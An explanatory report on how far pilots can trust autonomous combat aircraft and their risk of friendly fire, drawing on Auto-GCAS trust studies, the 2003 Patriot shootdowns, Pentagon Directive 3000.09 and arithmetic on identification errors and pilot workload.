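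The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a web page from 2019 or later, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Before the system entered service, AFMC Command News had reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life. The reported saves are more believable than most claims of avoided accidents because the system acts only when a crash is very close, though a conscious pilot might sometimes have pulled up in time.

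For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The lack of false alarms mattered most. The pilots had also seen the system work, and it flew the same kind of pull-up they had learned in training. Two arrows on the pilot's display move together as the system gets closer to taking over, so its takeovers seldom surprised them. In Lee and See's terms, the pilots saw the system's performance in the tests and part of its process in the arrows, and they agreed with the purpose expressed in its ranked aims.

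Test pilots are an unusual group, however. They knew the engineers, and Koltai and colleagues found that a high opinion of the development team raised their trust before they had flown the system. A squadron pilot would have to decide whether to trust the system knowing less about the people who built it.

Pilots could also trust the system too much. Its designers expected it to prevent up to 98% of the ground collisions in past records, so suppose it fails in 2% of the dives where a pilot needs it. If a pilot gets into such a dive by accident once in 100,000 flights, the system fails once in 5 million flights. If the pilot starts using the arrows to fly closer to the ground, and needs rescuing once in 100 flights, the system fails once in 5,000. Lyons and colleagues warn against this kind of misuse.

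### Why a tactical partner is harder to trust

Auto-GCAS has to predict only whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The ground doesn't move, and it can't deceive the system. A test pilot can check the system by diving at a mountain. When a crash is imminent, the pilot would usually die without the system's help, so even an imperfect recovery is welcome, and everyone can see afterwards whether it worked.

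A CCA makes many decisions whose results may never become clear. If it flies a long way round a suspected missile site and nothing happens, the pilot can't tell whether the detour was wise or unnecessary. It also has far more chances to make a visible mistake. If it makes 50 tactical decisions in a flight, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of a flight without a mistake is

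0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

The pilot would then see a mistake on about four flights in ten, whereas many F-16 pilots will never need Auto-GCAS.

Frequent contact lets pilots learn for themselves how a CCA behaves, while for Auto-GCAS they mostly depend on test results and colleagues' stories. But what they learn about a CCA may go out of date whenever engineers update its software, which Shield AI hopes to do overnight.

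### How to build trust, and how much

Involving pilots early has the best evidence behind it. The Auto-GCAS pilots helped shape the design as well as approve it, because their dives produced the 1.5-second rule. A CCA programme could similarly measure how long a pilot can leave different tasks to the aircraft before wanting a report.

Joint training and repeated simulation are the most common proposals. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that pilots build trust in an AI system, as they do in a human wingman, through repeated interaction, transparency and continuous checks. This works only if the practice reveals where the system is weak. In the haze example, a pilot who used the aid in 50 encounters could expect three errors in ten hazy encounters and two in 40 clear ones. A pilot who remembers only the total of five errors will put the aid's accuracy at 90% and miss that it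 errs more often in haze. Instructors should therefore include more of the difficult conditions than pilots would normally meet, and show pilots the results for each condition separately. A simulator still can't reveal a weakness that its designers don't know about.

In combat, an AI's explanations have to be as brief as those for an airline crew in an emergency. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* suggests that the AI give a recommendation with its reason, a confidence level and the next action. The pilots in Lopez and colleagues' study wanted a fuller explanation, which belongs in the debriefing, when they have time to compare it with the recordings.

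Air traffic controllers already practise the selective reliance that these proposals aim for. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, watched controllers in two British operations rooms and held discussions with 12 of them. One said that at least half of the possible conflicts a warning tool showed for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts. Another considered 90% of a tool's output "spot on" and knew from experience where to be careful. The researchers call the boundaries between a tool's stronger and weaker performance "trust contours". Their follow-up, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), describes how controllers check a doubtful output against other tools and learn about unusual cases from colleagues.

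The controllers' experience is good evidence that people can work safely with an imperfect tool if they know its faults, though the researchers did not measure how often controllers were right to doubt it. Controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling to stay qualified, and they work regularly with the same colleagues. A fighter pilot who only occasionally flies with a CCA would learn its faults more slowly.

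Aviation workers are more cautious than enthusiastic about AI in general. In an EASA survey published in 2025, professionals gave several imagined uses of AI an average of about 4.4 out of 7 for acceptance, trust and comfort, and about two thirds rejected at least one of the uses. The answers may help regulators anticipate resistance, but they are a poor predictor of how far people would rely on a system they had used.

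The main objection to trust-building programmes is that they can raise trust without making the aircraft more reliable. This is dangerous if the pilot is already inclined to believe the software. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a drone that rapidly offers its pilot a list of targets, one of which is a civilian aircraft wrongly marked as a threat. A pilot who trusts the drone more and has less time to check the list is more likely to miss the error. Judging how much trust is right requires measuring how often a CCA identifies aircraft correctly in realistic conditions.

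Supporters can fairly reply that pilots can't learn what a CCA does well without flying with it. Pilots could start with jobs where a mistake would do little harm, such as acting as a decoy, and keep a record of how the CCA performs in each set of conditions. They would need a long record to justify relying on it much. A pilot who has seen a CCA identify 20 aircraft correctly in a row can be 95% confident only that it is right at least 86% of the time in similar conditions, because 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. That lower bound is barely above the 85% that the pilot in the haze example achieved alone.

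## Could an autonomous combat aircraft attack its own side?

An autonomous combat aircraft could attack its own side, most likely by mistaking a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Fratricide, or friendly fire, is an attack by a force on its own or allied people or equipment. It has happened with human crews and with conventional automation, and trained models could cause it in new ways. The public missile tests of 2026 provide almost no evidence of how likely it is, because the collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) fired at digital targets.

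### From a radar echo to a missile

Suppose a CCA is flying ahead of an F-22 when an allied fighter approaches on its way home. The CCA's radar echo shows the fighter's distance, direction and speed, but not which side it is on.

Tracking software then joins successive echoes into a track. If the radar updates every four seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second moves a kilometre between updates. When a friendly aircraft and an enemy pass within a few hundred metres of each other, the software may attach each new echo to the wrong track. The friendly aircraft is then labelled "hostile" and could be attacked even if every later step works correctly.

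Friendly aircraft can share their positions over a data link, but the data may be out of date. If an allied fighter's position arrives ten seconds late, the fighter has already moved 2.5 km. The CCA's map then shows a friendly aircraft where there is no radar echo, and an unexplained echo appears 2.5 km away. Crews may also stop transmitting to hide from the enemy, which removes their aircraft from the CCA's map.

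The next step is identification. Most military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder, a radio that sends a coded reply when it receives a coded signal. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off, jammed or set to the wrong code. Civil aircraft can't reply to the military codes at all.

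A classifier can help identify an aircraft by comparing its radar echo or radio emissions with known examples. A simple classifier trained on ten types of aircraft has to divide its confidence among those ten. If an ally has just fitted a new radar, the classifier may assign 90% confidence to an enemy type because nothing in its training data fits better. Even correctly identifying the type doesn't establish which side the aircraft is on, since several NATO countries have flown Soviet-designed MiG-29s.

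The pilot who authorises the shot usually sees a symbol without the evidence behind it. MIT Technology Review describes how the Patriot air-defence system shows its computers' conclusions as icons. A hostile icon may look the same whether it is based on three sources or on one unanswered identification request.

A missile can hit an allied aircraft even when the decision to fire was correct. An AIM-120 can receive updates on its target for part of its flight, then searches for the target with its own radar. If an allied fighter has moved close to the target by then, the missile may home in on the ally instead.

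### Collision with a friendly aircraft

A CCA could also kill a friendly pilot by flying into their aircraft. Better identification would not prevent this, because the software could label the F-22 correctly and still turn into its path. Suppose the two fly side by side, 150 metres apart, and the CCA turns towards the F-22 with a sideways acceleration of 2 g, or about 20 metres per second squared. The time to impact is

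√(2 × 150 ÷ 20) ≈ 3.9 seconds

The F-22 pilot may be looking at a display for most of that time. A separate monitoring system could enforce a minimum distance from every friendly aircraft, much as the X-62A's computer enforces that aircraft's flight limits. But it would need accurate positions, because with stale data it would measure the distance from where a friendly aircraft used to be.

### What a second check is worth

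Suppose 100 tracks appear during a mission and 90 of them are friendly. A classifier calls 1% of the friends hostile and catches 99% of the enemies. On average, it labels 0.9 friends and 9.9 enemies as hostile, so the share of its hostile calls that are friends is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.9) ≈ 8%

Now add an IFF check before any shot. It fails to recognise 5% of friends and never passes an enemy as friendly. If its failures are unrelated to the classifier's, 0.9 × 5% = 0.045 friends are left, and the share falls to

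0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 9.9) ≈ 0.5%

This large improvement depends on the IFF check failing for only 5% of the friendly aircraft that the classifier misidentified. If it fails more often for those aircraft, much of the benefit disappears.

| Wrongly labelled friends that the IFF check also fails to recognise | Friends among the remaining hostile calls |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 0.5% |
| 50% | 4.3% |
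| 100% | 8.3% |

Jamming can make the two checks fail together, because radio noise may block IFF replies and also degrade the radar data that the classifier uses. Shared data can have the same effect without any enemy action. If the classifier already treats a missing IFF reply as a sign of an enemy, the IFF check adds no new evidence. And if two CCAs receive the same wrong position over a data link, their agreement does not confirm that the position is right.

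The mix of aircraft matters too, as it did for faults in healthy fleets. The odds that a hostile call is right are

(enemies ÷ friends) × (99% ÷ 1%)

If there are 10 enemies and 90 friends, the odds are 11 to 1 that an identification as an enemy is correct. The odds are about 40 to 1 that it is wrong when there is only one enemy for every 4,000 friends, which is roughly the ratio US Patriot crews faced in Iraq in 2003.

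### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air defence system uses conventional automation to track and classify approaching missiles and aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

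On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The crew was watching for ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried its identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

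The symbol was wrong because engineers had based Patriot's criteria on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The criteria were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. One criterion was the lack of an IFF reply, so the crew's query added much less than an independent check would have.

Ground staff had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The inquiry concluded that the IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show. There were procedures for returning without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it had failed. Allied aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

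The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the air traffic. The inquiry thought such a picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The crew had also learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had practised recognising generic threats more than false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

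US Central Command said a transponder failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement (DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, which also included those rules and procedures. The British account is more useful to designers because a working transponder would have saved the Tornado's crew but left the battery a danger to the next aircraft whose transponder failed.

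The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, which Patriot had classified as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* discusses those killed, including the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and attacked it. Fox News reported that the battery had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first. The machine's error may therefore have led to the crew's mistake.

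The Defense Science Board found that encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of operational testing, argued that almost any aircraft over Iraq had to be American or British (the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*). He wanted much stricter rules for firing if Patriot couldn't tell an aircraft from a missile.

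These cases can't show how often a trained model would misidentify a friendly aircraft, because Patriot's criteria were written rules. They are strong evidence, however, that human authorisation can add little protection. A trained crew made the final decision to fire on the Tornado, but the information they had, the time limit and their training all favoured firing.

### Human crews make the same mistake

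In April 1994, the pilots of two US F-15s mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, but both crew members ejected. The War Zone includes the Tornado in a survey of such incidents and calls them nothing new in modern air warfare.

A fair comparison therefore measures an autonomous aircraft against real crews, not perfect ones. This requires friendly-fire rates, and the result depends heavily on what one counts. For example, the figures for Patriot in 2003 can be used to reach three very different results.

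| What to count | Friendly aircraft shot down by Patriot |
|---|---|
| Allied flights (41,000) | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Times a Patriot unit observed a friendly aircraft (2 million, assumed) | 1 in a million |
| Targets engaged in these accounts (nine missiles and two aircraft) | 18% |

The Defense Science Board estimated only that the possible observations numbered in the millions. By counting errors per observation, a manufacturer could truthfully claim a one-in-a-million error rate for a system that hit its own side almost one in every five times it chose a target.

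An air force would need about 61,500 flights without a friendly-fire shootdown to show with 95% confidence that CCAs shoot down friends no more than once in 20,500 flights. The conditions would also have to be comparable, with similar numbers of friends and enemies and similar jamming. To compare CCAs directly with fighter pilots, the air force would need to know how often pilots had a friend within range, had a reason to suspect it, and correctly held fire. That figure may not exist, because pilots don't file accident reports when they correctly hold fire.

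### Who has raised the concern

In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Gallego warned that weakening the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons "risks friendly fire and civilian harm incidents" (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would prevent such incidents, including those that follow a targeting recommendation from AI software.

Gallego also feared that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people. Such an incident could lead an ally to withdraw American access to its bases or airspace. Deception is a more serious problem for testers than accidental error, because a classifier that mislabels 1% of friendly forces in ordinary conditions may mislabel far more when an opponent chooses the conditions.

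The letter concerns autonomous weapons in general, while Browne and colleagues write about combat aircraft, whose displays they describe as "sometimes showing friendly aircraft as enemies, enemy aircraft as friendlies". They expect crews to devote scarce attention to uncrewed aircraft ranging from "marginally functional to completely unpredictable". Both warnings are convincing accounts of how fratricide could happen, but neither includes a figure for how often it would.

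The White House takes the opposite view of the rule change that worried Gallego. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the new policy is meant to speed up the use of AI while ensuring that systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". Those aims can coexist if testing keeps up with the faster schedule.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Gallego's letter was about Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

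The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot. A Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense said the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon. But it does require people who authorise or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

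Under the directive, an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If the F-22 pilot picks out one aircraft and the CCA attacks it, the CCA is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot lets the CCA attack anything hostile in an area, the CCA is probably autonomous. Senior officials generally have to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service.

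The Air Force's promise that CCAs will fire "within pilot-defined parameters" could describe either arrangement. Just Security notes that people routinely confuse these categories and warns that imprecise terms could cause dangerous oversights. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system. This definition would suit fratricide well, because the fatal error may occur in a data link or another aircraft's sensor.

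The directive also addresses failures through design. The earlier 2012 edition listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That edition defined an unintended engagement as one that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. An attack on friendly forces fits that definition even if an operator approved it.

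The directive may soon change. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language account of a Washington Post report.

Congress has started to take a closer interest. The defence act for 2026 has a section on notifying lawmakers of waivers under the directive (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate bill is more detailed than the House version, which leaves more to the Pentagon. The Senate bill's passage was uncertain.

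International rules currently offer little extra protection. In September 2026, the United States and Russia got negotiators to remove a provision for humans to check AI-selected targets from a draft UN text, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which cites the Washington Post. The draft was only advisory, but the Air Force promises that same check for its CCAs.

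### Zones, lost links and abort commands

An engagement zone limits where a CCA may attack, and Gallego lists geographic limits among the directive's existing safeguards. A zone works well if commanders can keep friendly forces out of it. But at 300 metres a second, a friendly aircraft 20 km outside the boundary can reach it in 67 seconds. Permission to fire therefore needs a short time limit as well as a boundary. The CCA also needs an accurate position to apply the boundary correctly, so interference with satellite navigation could shift the area where it attacks without anyone noticing.

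The directive does not let an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon choose new targets after it loses contact. It may still attack a target that an operator selected earlier, but this is safe only if the CCA is still following the same aircraft. If the CCA swaps the tracks of a friendly and an enemy aircraft after the link fails, it could attack the friendly one under an authorisation that was correct when the pilot gave it.

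Returning to base avoids that risk, but a CCA flying home without a link could look much like the Tornado did, an unexplained aircraft descending towards a defended base. Its route should therefore follow a corridor that the air-defence crews know about, and somebody should test its IFF after take-off. After the Tornado's loss, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended such a test, along with a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. On a CCA, that warning would have to reach a pilot in another aircraft.

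A person can abort an attack only if the command reaches the CCA, and jamming can block it. Designers can instead require the CCA to keep receiving permission until it fires, so that jamming stops the attack. However, an enemy can then protect a real target by jamming the link. That seems acceptable for most attacks, though it might not be to a commander defending a carrier from incoming missiles.

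Neither method helps much after launch. A missile that averages 1,000 metres a second needs 30 seconds to reach a target 30 km away, and can accept instructions for only part of that time.

### Does the pilot have time to check?

Checking a firing request usefully takes longer than pressing a button. The pilot might look at where the track came from, compare it with the planned routes of friendly aircraft and ask a controller. Suppose each check takes 20 seconds, and each CCA sends a firing request once every two minutes on average, at random times. With four CCAs, the pilot gets an average of two requests a minute and spends 40 seconds of each minute checking them.

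Requests also have to wait for each other. If ρ is the share of the pilot's time that goes on checks and s is the length of a check, the average wait before the check begins is

ρ × s ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

| CCAs | Share of time spent checking | Average time from request to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 25 seconds |
| 4 | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 5 | 83% | 70 seconds |
| 6 | 100% | The queue keeps growing |

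With four CCAs, two aircraft closing at 600 metres a second would be 24 km nearer by the time the pilot answered. These figures also depend on the pilot dropping everything else whenever a request arrives, which is impossible in a fight.

Real requests to fire would be rarer over a whole mission, because each CCA carries only a few missiles. But they would tend to come close together, since several CCAs would meet the same enemy formation at about the same time. One pilot could plausibly check an occasional shot by one or two CCAs properly. Human authorisation is a much weaker safeguard when four or more send a burst of requests.

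The pilot could keep up by spending only five seconds on each request. If such a hurried check caught only half of the friends wrongly labelled hostile, friends would make up 4.3% of the contacts still labelled hostile in the earlier example. The official description of the system would not change, because the pilot would still authorise every shot.

Even with more time, an F-22 pilot would need to check a CCA's target against a source that doesn't depend on the CCA, such as the F-22's own radar. The Patriot crew had a minute to assess one track and no aircraft to fly, but their main problem was a lack of independent evidence. A pilot who checks the target on a display fed by the same CCA has the same problem. The best time to use such a source may be before the fight, when the pilot can choose individual targets and rule out whole areas where friendly aircraft are flying.

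### Why military approval doesn't settle the question

Civil regulators set ceilings on failure rates, but the US armed services are more flexible about risk when they approve their own aircraft. Under the US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade each hazard by severity and probability and try to reduce it, and an official with enough authority can then accept the remaining risk. This flexibility is reasonable in war, when grounding an aircraft can also lead to deaths. But an F-22 pilot can't tell from approval alone how safe it is to fly in front of an armed CCA.

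Airworthiness approval covers whether an aircraft can fly safely, including its structure, engine and flight controls, but not whether it chooses targets correctly. A CCA could meet every airworthiness requirement and still attack friendly forces. Evidence about how well it identifies targets has to come from weapon-safety reviews, operational tests and the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires, and much of that evidence is secret.

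Even a modest target could require a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier labels no more than one friend in 10,000 as hostile, testers need about 30,000 independent encounters without an error. Thousands of passes by the same four F-22s would not count as independent encounters. Testers could also have to start again with each new version of the classifier.

Pressure to field such systems is growing. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to start operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

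### Could AI prevent friendly fire?

In February 2026, The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* reported a test in which an AI model in an F-35 identified unknown emitters, meaning sources of radar or radio signals. Lockheed Martin, which built and trained the model, calls it the first tactical AI model to produce an independent identification on a pilot's display in flight. The company says that during the test, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, the model resolved ambiguities between emitters, improved the pilot's awareness and shortened decision times.

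According to The Jerusalem Post, the pilot still reviews the result and makes the final decision. This is a sensible use of machine learning because a second identification can expose an error in the first. The model may be "independent" of the F-35's other software, but if both use the same sensors, a false signal could cause errors in both. The claims about awareness and speed are also the maker's own. For fratricide, the most important figure is how often the model misidentifies a friend as hostile, especially when the existing system has already made that mistake.

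Such software could probably prevent some losses. The Patriot crew saw one symbol and had a minute to think. A program with access to the whole air picture could have shown them that the "missile" had come from Iraq behind another Tornado, at the speed and height set for returning aircraft, and that friends outnumbered enemies by thousands to one. Engineers could write several of these comparisons as rules, so the program would not need to be a trained model. A trained model would help more with ambiguous signals, where nobody can write down every difference between a friend and an enemy.

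But that program would have needed the communications equipment that the battery lacked, because software can't combine data it doesn't receive. The Defense Science Board blamed poor links between systems as well as poor identification.

The Patriot crew fired because they believed a missile was about to hit them. A CCA has nobody aboard, so it can hold its fire when the evidence is doubtful and risk only the aircraft. Commanders could therefore require a higher standard of identification from a CCA defending itself than from a pilot doing the same. That standard is harder to apply when the CCA is protecting the F-22, because waiting then puts the F-22's pilot at risk.
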